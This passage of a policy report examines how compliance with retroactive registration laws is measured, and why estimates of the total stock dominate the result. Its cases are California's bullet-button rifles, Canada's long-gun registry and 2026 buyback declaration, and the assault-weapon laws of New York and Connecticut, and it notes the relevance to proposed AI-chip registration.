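# Compliance when governments require owners to register things they already own, and what it implies for AI chips

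## What retroactive registration is and how compliance is measured

A retroactive registration mandate is a law that orders people to register something they already own. Governments have issued such orders for rifles, drones and industrial equipment, and there are now proposals to do the same for AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. It is hard to establish how many owners obey, mostly because nobody counted the items beforehand.

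Registering an item when it is sold is much easier than registering it later. In the United States, a licensed gun dealer may not hand a firearm to an ordinary customer until the FBI or a state agency has approved a background check, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control*. The dealer could lose their license for breaking the rules, and the customer will fill in a form to get the gun. A government that wants a record of the sale can therefore require the dealer to keep one.

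The government loses that leverage after the sale. The owner already has the item and gains little by reporting it, and the government may not know who the owner is. American dealers do not have to report their sales volumes to the federal firearms bureau, the ATF, so the paper trail stops when a gun reaches the shop, according to The Trace (2023), a news outlet that covers guns. Officials can only announce the requirement and wait for owners to come forward, unless a third party, such as a seller, importer or licensing office, kept a record of who has what.

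California's law on "bullet-button" rifles has most of the usual parts. A bullet button is a magazine lock that opens only with a tool, and manufacturers had used it to sell rifles that fell outside the state's older ban on assault weapons. ("Assault weapon" is a legal category that mainly covers semi-automatic rifles with listed features, and its definition varies by statute.) Two 2016 bills closed this gap. The registration requirement covered bullet-button rifles that Californians lawfully possessed before January 1, 2017, according to the California Department of Justice's *Bullet-Button Assault-Weapon Registration Information*. The deadline was originally the start of 2018 but was extended to the end of June that year. Gun Owners of California, a lobbying group, warned its members that owners had to send in photographs and proof of residency. Owners who registered could keep rifles that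 nobody could newly buy, an arrangement called grandfathering.

These laws also commonly require a fee and set a penalty for owners who keep the item without registering it. Some add an amnesty, a period in which owners can register late or surrender the item without prosecution.

### The compliance rate

The compliance rate is the number of items registered, or otherwise brought within the law, divided by the stock, which is the total number of items subject to the duty, registered or not. Officials can get the first number from their own database, but they nearly always have to estimate the stock.

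Suppose a government orders owners of some device to register it, and 50,000 registrations arrive.

| Assumed stock | Registrations | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 100% |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 50% |
| 350,000 | 50,000 | 14% |

The owners did the same thing in every row. If the highest estimate of a stock is seven times the lowest, the highest compliance rate will also be seven times the lowest, and counting registrations more carefully does not narrow the gap. New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General reported in *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020) that police estimates of the number of guns banned in 2019 ran from about 55,000 to 240,000, a more than fourfold range. A register can firmly establish only the minimum size of the stock, since there must be at least as many items as people have validly registered.

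Estimates of the total can become a political issue. Vic Toews, a Canadian minister, complained to a parliamentary committee that the previous government had kept cutting its estimate of the country's rifles and shotguns, which made compliance with its registry seem to climb. With 14 million guns and one million registered, he said in remarks reproduced by openparliament.ca, the rate is obviously low, and a smaller total makes it look much better. Whether or not he was being fair to the earlier officials, his arithmetic is right, and opponents of a register can likewise use a higher estimate to make compliance look worse.

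Coverage, as distinct from compliance, is the share of what matters that the register captures. Suppose one company owns 100,000 chips and a thousand hobbyists own ten each. If only the company registers, about 0.1 percent of owners have complied, but the register holds 91 percent of the chips. The register's share of total computing power could be higher still if the hobbyists' chips are old. American gun ownership is also concentrated, though less so. Berrigan, Azrael and Miller (2022), in *The Number and Type of Private Firearms in the United States*, found that the half of gun owners with more than two guns held 87 percent of all guns.

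### How people estimate a stock

Researchers have worked harder to estimate the number of guns than of any other item, so guns best illustrate the methods. If the estimate is too low, compliance looks higher than it is, and vice versa.

Household surveys mostly undercount gun owners, because some owners do not admit to owning a gun. Rafferty, Thrush and colleagues tested this in one Michigan county in the winter of 1991–92, in *Validity of a Household Gun Question in a Telephone Survey*. They telephoned homes where somebody had recently registered a handgun or bought a hunting license, and asked whether there was a gun in the household. About 11 percent of those who answered said there was none, and 8 percent of all those interviewed refused to answer. Some of the denials were probably true, since hunters can borrow rifles and people do sell handguns. But somebody in each of these homes had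 already put their name on a government list, and owners who avoid such lists seem more likely to avoid pollsters too.

A later attempt produced a much wider range. Researchers built statistical profiles of admitted gun owners and looked for matches among respondents who had denied owning a gun. Reason (2023) reported that 1,206 of 3,500 respondents said they owned guns, and between 220 and 1,036 more might have been hiding it, depending on how close a match the researchers required. The survey would therefore have missed between about 15 percent and nearly half of all owners. The researchers did not confirm that any particular person had lied.

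Survey respondents may sometimes not know whether there is a gun in their home. *Reporting Error in Household Gun Ownership in the 2000 General Social Survey* (Legault, 2013) found strong differences between what married men and married women reported about guns in the home, which should not happen if spouses live together and both know what is in the house.

Surveys can also overestimate the number of guns. Because ownership is so concentrated, a sample with a few too many big collectors will give an inflated total when scaled up to the whole country. Surveys also rely on owners to classify their guns, and their descriptions may not match the definition in any statute. The survey behind Berrigan and colleagues' work put the American stock in 2019 at 326 million guns, including 23 million that their owners described as "military-style" rifles.

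Ownership estimates based on production and import records tend to be too high, because the records count guns that entered the market but not those that have since left it. The Trace added up federal figures and found that more than 512 million guns had been made for or imported into the American market since 1899. Some guns rust, break, are smuggled abroad or are destroyed by police. The economist Philip Cook suggested deducting 1 percent a year, which he called a conservative "what-if" calculation. That removes over 120 million guns and leaves about 392 million. He was confident only that the true rate was above zero and probably below 5 percent. The records also count guns that have been shipped to dealers but not yet sold.

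The official total also omits some guns, which has the opposite effect, but these gaps look small. Between 2016 and 2020, an average of 30 percent of active licensed gunmakers failed to file their reports, though most of them were minor producers. One estimate for the decade to 2010 put unreported guns at under 1 percent of the official total. Guns that people print or assemble at home are also mostly missing.

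A worse problem is that trade categories rarely match legal ones. American makers produced about 1.3 million "miscellaneous" firearms in 2023, according to ATF's *Firearm Commerce Updates and New Analysis*. These are mainly frames and receivers, the bare bodies of guns, and a buyer can finish the same receiver as a rifle, a short-barreled rifle or perhaps a pistol. If a law covers only one of those, the production tables can't show how many covered guns exist. The Auditor-General's office in New Zealand noted that economists hired by the police had the same problem with import categories, and thought that even a large investment in better estimates would leave confidence low. The American production figures also aren't broken down by state, although most American registration laws operate at that level.

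The FBI publishes counts of background checks but cautions that they do not represent the number of guns sold. The Trace found that over 25 years there were twice as many checks as guns produced and imported. *Don't Let the Gun Lobby Fool You*, by the campaign group Giffords, reports that in one year concealed-carry and similar permits accounted for 14.8 million checks, more than half the total. Kentucky reruns checks on its permit holders every month. The raw count therefore usually overstates sales. It can also understate them, because one check can cover several guns, and because in 24 states holders of certain permits can buy from a dealer without a new check, as the industry's trade body conceded in a disclaimer that Bearing Arms reprinted in *National Shooting Sports Foundation Releases 2024 Adjusted NICS Checks Numbers* (2025). Even if checks matched sales exactly, they would cover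 only sales since 1998, when the published series starts, and not the guns people hold now.

That trade body, the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), publishes its own totals, which tend to be the highest in circulation. Its latest figures are 506.1 million guns in civilian hands and 32.1 million "modern sporting rifles", the industry's term for AR-15-style rifles, produced since 1990, as American Rifleman reported in *Firearm Ownership Reaches New Record*. According to NSSF's *Industry Intelligence Reports*, the foundation's production report is based mainly on manufacturers' filings to the ATF. The 392 million estimate relies on much the same raw data, so the report is not independent evidence against it. Most of the difference seems to come from whether a total subtracts guns that no longer exist.

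Where none of this is available, researchers rely on experts' guesses. Guesses for Switzerland have differed by a factor of ten, as have those for Yemen, according to *Estimating Civilian Owned Firearms* (2011), a research note from the Small Arms Survey in Geneva. The note recommends using as many methods as possible side by side, and warns that researchers who accept only verifiable evidence will tend to count too few guns.

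### Four ways to miscount

Even with a good stock estimate, the top of the fraction can go wrong.

Compliance rates can be wrong because owners and items are easy to confuse. By the end of June 2018, California had approved 6,213 people to register 12,519 bullet-button rifles, according to records that the Firearms Policy Coalition, a gun-rights group, published in *FPC Releases New Data on California DOJ Bullet Button Assault Weapon Registration* (2018) and a companion fact sheet. Dividing the number of people by the total number of rifles subject to registration would give about half the correct rate. The same confusion can affect the denominator, since many surveys measure the share of households with at least one gun but don't ask how many guns each household has.

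Some items leave the law's scope before the deadline. A Californian who did not want to register a rifle could take it apart or convert it so that it no longer met the definition, and an owner anywhere may be able to sell the item or move it to a place where the duty does not apply. All of this is lawful, and little of it leaves a record. Suppose a state has 100,000 rifles, and owners register 50,000, convert 30,000 and ignore the law with the other 20,000. Dividing registrations by the original stock gives a compliance rate of 50 percent. The rate is 80 percent if conversions count as compliance, or 71 percent if the converted rifles are removed from the stock. Either of these last two choices is defensible if the writer states it, but in practice hardly anyone knows how many rifles were converted.

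A compliance rate needs a date because some owners register late. In January 2022 California reopened its register for three months, after a federal judge ordered it to accept owners who had been unable to register in 2018 because of problems with the website. According to the California Department of Justice, owners qualified only if they declared under penalty of perjury that they had tried to register before the original deadline and failed for technical reasons. A count from 2018 leaves these people out, though they had tried to comply. Later totals can also mislead, because a register that includes new purchases will grow even if no more of the original owners register.

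The most serious confusion in the California case was between applications and registrations. On deadline day, 52,443 applications were still waiting, and the Firearms Policy Coalition estimated that the state would need another 2.15 years to process them. A lawyer for the state's Bureau of Firearms said that an application in process did not count as a registration. On that basis, the Washington Free Beacon used the coalition's figures to report that owners had registered only about 3 percent of the rifles concerned, which the coalition estimated at roughly 400,000. If the state went on to approve all the waiting applications, the rate would rise to about 16 percent.

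Within days of that report, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline *Assault weapon registrations in California are up 43% under new law* (2018). The state already had 157,540 assault weapons registered under earlier laws, and 43 percent of that is about 68,000. This is close to the 66,335 applications the state had received, including rejected ones, and far from the 12,519 it had approved. The headline figure therefore seems to have counted applications. It would have led readers to conclude that Californians were eager to comply, whereas the earlier report suggested that they were ignoring the law.

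### Comparing places without knowing the stock

When nobody knows how many of the items people own in either of two places, registrations per thousand residents can still indicate which place complied more. The census provides a reliable population figure for each. Suppose one state registers 50,000 rifles among 5 million people, or 10 per thousand, and another registers 50,000 among 20 million, or 2.5 per thousand. If residents of both states owned such rifles at the same rate to begin with, the unknown ownership rate cancels out, and compliance was four times as high in the smaller state. The comparison does not show the level of compliance in either state, which could be 80 percent against 20 or 8 percent against 2.

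Comparing registrations per resident is also unreliable where gun ownership differs. The Small Arms Survey put civilian guns at 89 per hundred residents in the United States and 0.4 in Ghana, so a per-resident count would mostly measure how many guns there were to register. The comparison is more useful between neighboring states with similar habits. Ownership alone could explain the fourfold difference above only if people in the smaller state had owned four times as many of the rifles per head.

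## Canada's long-gun registry and its 2026 declaration of banned rifles

By 2011 Canada had spent more than a decade trying to register every rifle and shotgun. The register held 7.8 million guns, but officials could not say what share of the country's rifles and shotguns that was. In 2026 the federal government asked owners of newly banned rifles to declare them. It got a precise count of the guns declared, which some news reports gave as 39 percent of the banned guns and others as about half.

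### The registry, 1995 to 2012

Canadians have had to register handguns since 1934, and from 1977 the police screened everybody who bought a firearm, as Gary Mauser recounts in *Misfire*. Mauser, a professor at Simon Fraser University who opposed the registry, published his criticism through the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank.

The Firearms Act of 1995 extended registration to long guns, the rifles and shotguns that most Canadian gun owners keep. Allan Rock, the justice minister, told Parliament that this would help the police and stop the underground market. He also expected owners to store their guns more carefully once the guns were registered in their names, which would leave fewer for burglars to steal. Mauser (2007), in *Hubris in the North*, quotes these speeches and argues that the law achieved none of these aims. Mauser had argued earlier that a register is useful to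 the police only if nearly everybody complies.

Canada required every gun owner to have a license by January 1, 2001, and to register each gun by January 1, 2003. Licensing owners first made sense because it gave officials a list of people to write to about their guns. But an owner who had skipped the license could hardly register a rifle two years later without admitting to having kept it unlawfully in the meantime.

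The licensing stage went badly. The agency in charge grew from a handful of employees to more than 1,700 by July 2000, counting staff at associated agencies, but still had a backlog of over a million applications. It sped up processing, reportedly to one application every five minutes, and gave owners six more months before anyone would charge them for lacking a license. Anyone who knowingly ignored the law could in theory go to prison for ten years. But according to Mauser, the national police force, the RCMP, had unofficially indicated that it would not look for such people, though it might have to lay charges if it came across an unregistered gun. He also pointed out that a family needed only one "official" owner for everyone in the house to have access to a gun.

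Enforcement weakened further once the registration deadline arrived. Several provinces, including Alberta and Saskatchewan, announced that they would not prosecute people merely for failing to register a long gun, and provincial prosecutors handle most criminal cases in Canada.

The cost also became a scandal. The government had forecast $85 million over five years (all sums in this section are in Canadian dollars). The Justice Department had originally told Parliament to expect a net cost of $2 million, because fees would pay for nearly everything. Mauser used freedom-of-information requests to estimate that spending had reached $600 million or more by 2001. In December 2002 the Auditor General, Sheila Fraser, reported that the program would cost about $1 billion by 2004–05. She cut her audit short because the department's financial information was too poor to show the full cost.

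In her 2006 follow-up report, she put the program's net cost up to March 2005 at $946 million. She also criticized the program for having no performance targets and little evidence of any effect on public safety, and she questioned the quality of the registration data. Data quality matters for measuring compliance because duplicate or mistaken entries inflate the number of guns that owners appear to have registered.

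The Conservatives, who had promised to scrap the registry, took office in 2006 and announced an amnesty for owners who had missed the deadline. The amnesty might bring in people who had stayed away because they were already late. Registering a gun and renewing a license had become free, and owners could do more of the paperwork online. The registry's head told a parliamentary committee that the office was still accepting late applications, "no questions asked", according to testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca. The head did not think anybody "truly knows" how many guns were still missing from the registry.

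An amnesty can also discourage registration. An owner who has already waited four years, and who sees that the government wants to abolish the register, may reasonably keep waiting. Those who did no longer had to register their ordinary long guns after 2012, when Parliament ended the requirement and ordered officials to destroy the records.

Handguns and other "restricted" or "prohibited" firearms stayed on the register, which held 1,253,010 guns at the end of 2025, according to the RCMP's *2025 Commissioner of Firearms Report* (2026). When any other gun changes hands, the government now checks the buyer's license, and it issued 417,748 reference numbers for such transfers in 2025. This gives it some information about sales, but none about the guns that owners keep.

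### How much of the stock the registry reached

*Estimated Number of Illicit Firearms and of Privately Owned Firearms* (Alpers, 2016) lists the registry's totals, which include handguns, for its last four full years.

| Year | Registered firearms | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 7,313,247 | |
| 2009 | 7,459,504 | 146,257 |
| 2010 | 7,621,150 | 161,646 |
| 2011 | 7,835,753 | 214,603 |

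The increases got larger each year. Free registration and the amnesty could have led more owners to register guns they already had, but Canadians could also have been buying more new guns, every one of which was registered when sold. The totals do not separate old guns from new ones, so they cannot show whether the easier terms worked.

Alpers also estimates that there were 8,044,572 privately owned guns in 2008, registered or not. This figure can't be used to measure compliance, because Alpers got it by adding 10 percent to the registered total, following a United Nations convention for estimating illicit guns. That method would give a compliance rate of 91 percent in any year and any country, however many owners had ignored the law.

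The independent estimates mostly start from the number of owners. In 1995 the Justice Department estimated that about 3.5 million Canadians owned guns. Mauser reanalyzed the department's survey, added surveys of his own, and arrived at about 5 million. By 2001 the department had lowered its estimate to 2.4 million. Mauser put the average at slightly more than two guns per owner, so doubling each count of owners gives a rough, slightly low estimate of the number of guns. The table compares the 2008 register with each of these estimates, and with the figure of 14 million long guns that the minister Vic Toews used when he accused earlier officials of shrinking their estimates.

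| Estimate | Owners | Guns, at two per owner | 2008 register as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department, 2001 | 2.4 million | 4.8 million | 152% |
| Justice Department, 1995 | 3.5 million | 7 million | 104% |
| Mauser, for 1995 | 5 million | 10 million | 73% |
| Toews's example | not given | 14 million | 52% |

The first row is impossible, and the second nearly so. New purchases between 2001 and 2008 and guns in shops account for some of the excess, but are unlikely to account for 2.5 million guns. Either the department had missed a great many owners or the average owner had more than two guns. At three guns each, 2.4 million owners would have had 7.2 million guns, almost exactly the number in the register. The rate is just as sensitive to this average at the other end of the range. If Mauser's 5 million owners had two and a half guns each, the rate would drop from 73 percent to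 59 percent.

Toews was right that the official estimate fell and that this made compliance look better, at least for owners. The estimated number of owners fell by nearly a third in six years, which raises any compliance rate calculated from it by 46 percent even if no more owners comply. Whether officials lowered the estimate to flatter the program is less clear. Mauser had every reason to suspect them, but he offered a more ordinary explanation. The department had assumed that about a million people had given up all their guns. That should have put roughly two million guns on the market or in police hands, and he could find no record of anything close to that. He concluded that many owners had kept their guns without a license and, after years of government advertising about the penalties, had stopped admitting to pollsters that they had any. If so, the law had made the survey that officials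 used to measure compliance unreliable.

Mauser's own forecast was not very accurate either. Surveys had found that the share of owners who intended to comply fell from 72 percent in 1995 to 58 percent in 1997, and in 2001 he thought it had fallen further. Yet his estimate of 5 million owners implies that by 2008 the register held between 59 and 73 percent of all guns. Some of those registrations came from new sales, which needed no cooperation from existing owners. Still, the register would have held less than half of Canada's guns in 2008 only if there were more than 14.6 million of them, which is more than even Toews's example. It seems likely that most guns were registered by then, five years late and at enormous expense, but a more exact share depends on which estimate of the total one uses.

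Toews preferred to rely on licensing. In the same testimony on openparliament.ca, he argued that licensing at least gives the government an accurate record of who may own guns, though he conceded that criminals don't apply for licenses. Canada has kept licensing and had 2,473,661 license holders at the end of 2025.

### Quebec starts again

Quebec went to court to keep the federal records on its own residents. It lost at the Supreme Court of Canada in 2015, so it had to build a new long-gun register from scratch. Owners had a year to comply, until late January 2019.

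Quebec officials had expected about 1.6 million guns. With less than three weeks to go, owners had registered fewer than 285,000, or just under 18 percent, according to *Oh Canada, How's That Gun Registration Working Out?* (2019). The article appeared in America's 1st Freedom, a magazine of the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. It quoted Guy Morin, a Quebec activist who called the requirement insulting, but it also acknowledged that Quebeckers might own fewer guns than their government thought.

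Quebec had 502,695 license holders in 2025, which allows a rough check of that possibility. The official estimate implies about three guns per license holder, similar to the national average that the old registry suggests. Even if each license holder had only one long gun, 285,000 registrations would have covered just 57 percent of the total. The share could have been higher, because some license holders own no long gun and there may have been fewer license holders in 2019. But it is hard to find a plausible total for which a high share of guns was registered early.

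The count is still a poor guide to how many people eventually complied, because many owners leave this kind of paperwork until the last days or later. The federal registry was still taking late applications four years after its deadline. The 18 percent is best read as the response to eleven months of notice in a province where many owners had already registered the same guns with Ottawa and then seen Parliament discard the records.

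### The 2026 declaration

On May 1, 2020, the federal government banned more than 1,500 models of what it calls assault-style firearms, including the AR-15. It banned more in December 2024 and another 179 makes and models in March 2025 (Government of Canada, 2025). The total is now about 2,500. Canada did not grandfather these guns, so owners cannot keep them by registering them. An amnesty protects existing owners from prosecution while they get rid of the guns, and a buyback, the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program, offers money to those who do so through official channels.

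To be paid, an individual first had to declare each gun between January 19 and March 31, 2026. The 37,869 people who took part declared "more than 67,000" guns, according to the Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026). The Western Standard, a conservative news site, gave the exact number as 67,649, or about 1.8 guns per person. The official provincial counts add up to 67,640 without Nunavut's "less than 10", so 67,649 looks right.

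Four days before the deadline, Wilson (2026) wrote in *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP* that the government was citing 51,000 declarations in late March, so about a quarter of the total seems to have arrived in the final week or so.

#### Thirty-nine percent or half

CFJC Today's *Gun buyback tally of over 67,000 firearms falls well short* (2026), a Canadian Press story, put the tally at about half of the guns the government expected to be eligible. The Western Standard, crediting the Ottawa news service Blacklock's Reporter, put it at 39 percent. Both calculations are correct, but the first divides the tally by 136,000 guns and the second by 175,000.

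The 136,000 figure comes from the program's budget. Officials had set aside almost $250 million in compensation, enough for about that many guns. The total number of banned guns could be higher, since officials may have expected some owners to refuse and budgeted for fewer guns than exist. News reports and campaigners have nevertheless treated 136,000 as the total.

The 175,000 figure is harder to trace. The Western Standard called it an estimate of the prohibited firearms but did not say who made it. It may be the department's older estimate of 150,000, which covered only the guns banned in 2020, plus an allowance for the later bans. Nobody has published a calculation that would confirm this.

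Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2025) gives the basis for the 150,000 figure. About 110,000 of the guns had been "restricted" before the ban. Their owners had always had to register them, so the department knew who had them and where. The other 40,000 or so had been ordinary long guns, which the federal government had not required owners to register since 2012. The department estimated their number by taking records from 2012 and adding 25 percent for growth in the market.

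Public Safety Canada describes its 2012 source only as open-source records. Officials told a Senate committee that their estimate relied on police data more than a decade old, according to an earlier Western Standard report, and the long-gun registry closed in 2012. If the records came from that registry, any rifle that its owner failed to register in the 2000s would be missing from the denominator of the 2026 compliance rate, making compliance look higher than it was.

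The gun industry's trade association, the Canadian Sporting Arms and Ammunition Association, gave a far higher estimate of about 518,000 guns affected by the 2020 ban, according to the Parliamentary Budget Officer, who estimates the cost of government programs for Parliament. Nearly all of the disagreement is about unregistered guns. Subtracting the 110,000 guns that both sides can count leaves about 408,000 in the industry's estimate and 40,000 in the department's, a tenfold difference. The industry figure came from a survey of import permits, a method that tends to overcount. The Budget Officer could not fully reconcile the two estimates, so his 2021 estimate of the cost of compensation ran from $47 million to $756 million, depending on the number of guns, the share of owners who took part and the prices paid.

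| Denominator | Where it comes from | Rate, for 67,649 declared |
|---|---|---|
| 136,000 | Guns the federal budget could pay for | 50% |
| 150,000 | Public Safety Canada, 2020 ban only | 45% |
| 175,000 | Western Standard, source not given | 39% |
| 518,000 | Industry association, 2020 ban only | 13% |
| over 2 million | Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights | 3% |

The last figure comes from Tracey Wilson of the Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, the gun-owners' group that is challenging the ban in court. She did not explain how she got it. Wilson also complained that the government's target kept changing, from 136,000 to 151,000 to 155,000. Toews had made the same complaint earlier, but here the effect is small. Using 136,000 instead of 155,000 raises the rate from 44 percent to 50. The rates based on 150,000 and 518,000 are also somewhat too high, because owners could declare guns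 from all three bans, while those totals cover only the first.

The only firm check on the official estimate comes from businesses, and it suggests the estimate was too low. Public Safety Canada thought that businesses held about 9,000 of the guns banned in 2020, but by April 2025 it had collected more than 12,000 from them, at least a third more. Shops keep inventories and hold licenses, so their guns should have been easier to count than those of private owners. The error suggests that the official figure of 150,000 is more likely a minimum than a midpoint, though it doesn't prove the industry right about private owners. If the figure is a minimum, the true rate of declaration was probably below 45 percent, and it could be far below.

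The result is firmer for guns with known owners. Even if every gun declared by individuals and all 12,000 from businesses had been on the restricted list, about 30,000 of the 110,000 guns whose owners the government could name would remain unaccounted for. Some of those owners may have exported or deactivated their guns since 2020. The rest apparently let an offer of money lapse, even though the department making it knew what they had.

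#### Differences between provinces

The Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* (2026) lists the declarations by province. Public Safety Canada had separately reported that 39 percent of the formerly restricted guns were in Ontario, 21 percent in Alberta and 19 percent in British Columbia. Each province's declarations can be compared with its share of those guns, and also with its number of license holders.

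| Province | Guns declared | Per 1,000 license holders | Formerly restricted guns | Declared as a share of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | 15,600 | 41 | 20,900 | 75% |
| Ontario | 27,487 | 39 | 42,900 | 64% |
| Alberta | 7,334 | 19 | 23,100 | 32% |
| Quebec | 9,801 | 19 | at most 20,900 | at least 47% |
| Saskatchewan | 1,255 | 10 | not published | |

Every percentage in the last column is higher than the true compliance rate, because the numerator includes ordinary long guns and the denominator leaves them out. The same flaw affects each province, so comparisons between provinces should be more reliable than the percentages themselves. Owners in British Columbia declared more than twice as large a share as owners in Alberta.

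Quebec's compliance compares differently with Alberta's depending on whether declarations are measured against license holders or against the number of guns covered. Relative to license holders, Quebec did no better than Alberta, even though Quebec's government supported the program and Alberta's fought it. But Quebec has fewer of these guns to declare. It was not among the three provinces with the most, so its share of the guns cannot exceed British Columbia's 19 percent. On that basis, Quebec owners declared at least 47 percent of their guns, compared with 32 percent in Alberta.

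Several provincial governments refused to help, including Alberta, Saskatchewan, Manitoba, Ontario, and Newfoundland and Labrador. Refusal alone evidently did not determine compliance, since Ontario's owners declared about twice as large a share of their banned guns as Alberta's did. Alberta and Saskatchewan also passed laws that obstructed the program. Owners there could still fill in the federal form, but they had good reason to doubt that anyone would ever collect their guns or pay for them. Albertans may also have been more hostile to the ban to begin with, and the figures cannot separate the effect of that hostility from the effect of the laws.

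#### Declining the money and breaking the law

These percentages don't measure how many people obeyed the ban. The government said that taking part in the compensation program was voluntary but complying with the law was compulsory. An owner who declared nothing by March 31 lost only the chance of payment, and could still comply by paying to have the gun deactivated, handing it to the police for free or exporting it. There is no public count of how many owners have done so.

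The amnesty lets Indigenous people with constitutional hunting rights, and others who hunt to feed themselves, keep using previously unrestricted rifles until they can find a suitable replacement.

The deadline for giving up the guns has not arrived. When the declaration period closed, owners had until October 30, 2026, after which they could lose their gun license and face criminal charges. The government has since moved that date, so an owner who declared nothing and still has the rifle locked in a safe is within the law, as long as they keep to the amnesty's conditions. Strictly speaking, there is no compliance rate yet, because nobody can have missed the deadline.

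The declared guns also cannot all be counted as surrendered, because owners could withdraw at any time until collection. Wilson urged them to do so and gave out the telephone number to call. She argued that if the court challenge succeeded, those who had already handed in their rifles would not benefit.

### After the declaration deadline

On March 19, 2026, twelve days before declarations closed, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the challenge to the 2020 ban. In June, the government extended the amnesty (Bronskill, 2026, *CP NewsAlert*). It now covers all three bans and runs until 90 days after the Court's decision, which the Government of Yukon does not expect before mid-2027 (*Yukon Government reminds Yukoners federal firearms amnesty extends beyond October 30*, 2026). The gun-control group PolySeSouvient counts this as the fourth extension. When the old deadline of October 30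 arrived, the owners' coalition told its members that they could "let this date come and go without worry" (Wilson, 2026, *REMINDER*).

Collection went ahead in the meantime. Officials set up a mobile unit outside the police station in Steinbach, Manitoba, at the start of June and expected 95 submissions on the first day. Owners came by appointment and handed over their guns without leaving their cars, according to Walker's *Federal 'assault style' gun buy-back program makes MB debut* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Firearm collection timeline in Canada* (2026) lists dates from April to October, with none for Alberta or Saskatchewan. About 8,600 declared guns in those two provinces remain uncollected, according to PolySeSouvient's *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026).

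The government has not published how many guns it recovered from individuals. *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (Blacklock's Reporter, 2026) described 41 percent of the banned guns as "surrendered to police", but that figure is so close to the declaration rate that it may count declared guns instead.

Payments give a rough estimate of how many guns owners have handed in. Federal spending records list $58.4 million in compensation to individuals in an entry dated the end of September, according to Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners*. The outlet is right-wing and campaigns against the buyback, but anyone can look up the record it cites. The original budget allowed about $1,800 per gun. At that price the payments would cover some 32,000 guns, a little under half of the 68,717 that the government now lists as declared. The real number is probably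 higher, since Ontario was due to keep collecting into October and owners are paid after collection. The estimate could also be too low or too high if the guns handed in were cheaper or more expensive than the budget assumed.

By June 8, after the program had reopened to cover the later bans, businesses had claimed 74,073 guns, more than all individual owners combined. Shops cannot sell banned rifles, so a refund is worth more to them than the stock.

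The buyback for individuals ended in October. *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?* (Dhaliwal, 2026) reports that Gary Anandasangaree, the public safety minister, confirmed late that month that it was nearing its end despite the longer amnesty. Owners who held out have therefore given up perhaps $1,800 a gun for the chance to keep their guns. The head of the owners' coalition guessed that the government had no plans to pay them later.

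The Court heard the case on November 9 and 10, after opponents of the ban had lost in the lower courts (paNOW, *Legal battle over federal firearms ban heads to Supreme Court of Canada*, 2026). The government says the banned guns are not reasonable for hunting or sport, while the challengers say the decision to ban them was unreasonable and exceeded cabinet's legal powers. The case concerns only the guns banned in 2020, but Edward Burlew, a lawyer for another owners' group, expects the later bans to be struck down too if this one is (Bulowski, *Supreme Court to have final say on federal firearms ban*, 2026). If the Court upholds the ban, owners who still have their guns will have 90 days to get rid of them, and police in at least two provinces will be working under governments that have legislated against the buyback.

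## Assault-weapon registration in New York and Connecticut

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. New York enacted its SAFE Act the following month, and Connecticut passed a similar law in April 2013. Both states banned sales of a wide class of semi-automatic guns but let existing owners keep theirs if they registered them. Unlike Canadian owners in 2026, these owners did not have to give up their guns. Although the two neighboring states passed their laws less than three months apart, Connecticut received about six times as many registrations per resident as New York.

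### The two laws

New York already banned semi-automatic guns with a detachable magazine and two military-style features. The SAFE Act lowered the threshold to one feature, such as a flash suppressor (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill S2230*, 2013). Owners of guns that the older ban had grandfathered also had to register them. The law covered even small-caliber .22s, as state senator James Seward warned constituents in a fact sheet (Seward, in *New York's New Gun Control Law*).

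Like New York, Connecticut used a one-feature test for most rifles, but it also banned dozens of models by name, including the AR-15, along with copies of them (the Connecticut General Assembly's *Chapter 943*). This difference affects how many rifles each law covered, because a New Yorker could remove the pistol grip and other listed features from a rifle so that the law no longer applied, while Connecticut's law would still cover an AR-15 modified in the same way.

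| | New York | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|
| Guns covered | Semi-automatics with one listed feature, including .22s | Named models and their copies, plus most semi-automatics with one listed feature |
| Deadline | April 15, 2014 | January 1, 2014 |
| Fee | None | None in the statute |
| Proof | Owner's details and a description of each gun | Receipt, state sales form or notarized statement, plus a thumbprint |
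| Penalty | Misdemeanor, or a warning if the owner did not know | Felony, usually a misdemeanor for a first offense |
| Lawful alternatives | Remove the features, or sell to a dealer or out of state | Disable the gun, sell it through a dealer, move it out of state or surrender it |

New York gave owners a year to register, starting on April 15, 2013, according to Wyoming County's *Attention Pistol Permit Holders*. Registration was free. Owners had to renew it every five years, and each time the police would check that the owner could still lawfully have a gun.

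Connecticut required more paperwork. Owners needed a sales receipt or a state form recording the sale, and those who had neither needed an extra notarized statement, according to the Connecticut Department of Emergency Services and Public Protection's *Firearms and Permit Related Forms and Information*. All owners had to supply a thumbprint and sign in front of a notary. The state promised to keep names and addresses confidential, though the police could see them (Justia's *2015 Connecticut General Statutes*, 2015).

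Connecticut's penalty was also much harsher on paper. Keeping an unregistered gun was a felony that carried a year in prison, which a judge could not suspend. A first offense was a misdemeanor if the owner could prove they had the gun lawfully before the ban and had otherwise followed the rules on where to keep and use it.

One section of New York's law made it a felony to knowingly leave an existing gun unregistered, but another section overrode it and made the offense a misdemeanor at most. Seward's fact sheet mentioned the felony but not the override, so some owners may have thought the penalty was worse than it was. Anyone who had "unknowingly" failed to register would get a warning and 30 days to do it. An owner could therefore wait, claim not to have known about the requirement if the police ever found the rifle, and register it then.

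Owners in both states could also get rid of the gun. The Connecticut General Assembly's *PA 13-220* (2013) let them hand an unregistered gun to a dealer for sale in another state until the end of 2013. In New York, dealers could permanently modify newly banned guns in their inventory and keep selling them in the state, according to the Blooming Grove Police's *NY Safe Act FAQ*. Nobody has published a count of how many guns left either law's scope in these ways.

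### New York's 44,485 guns

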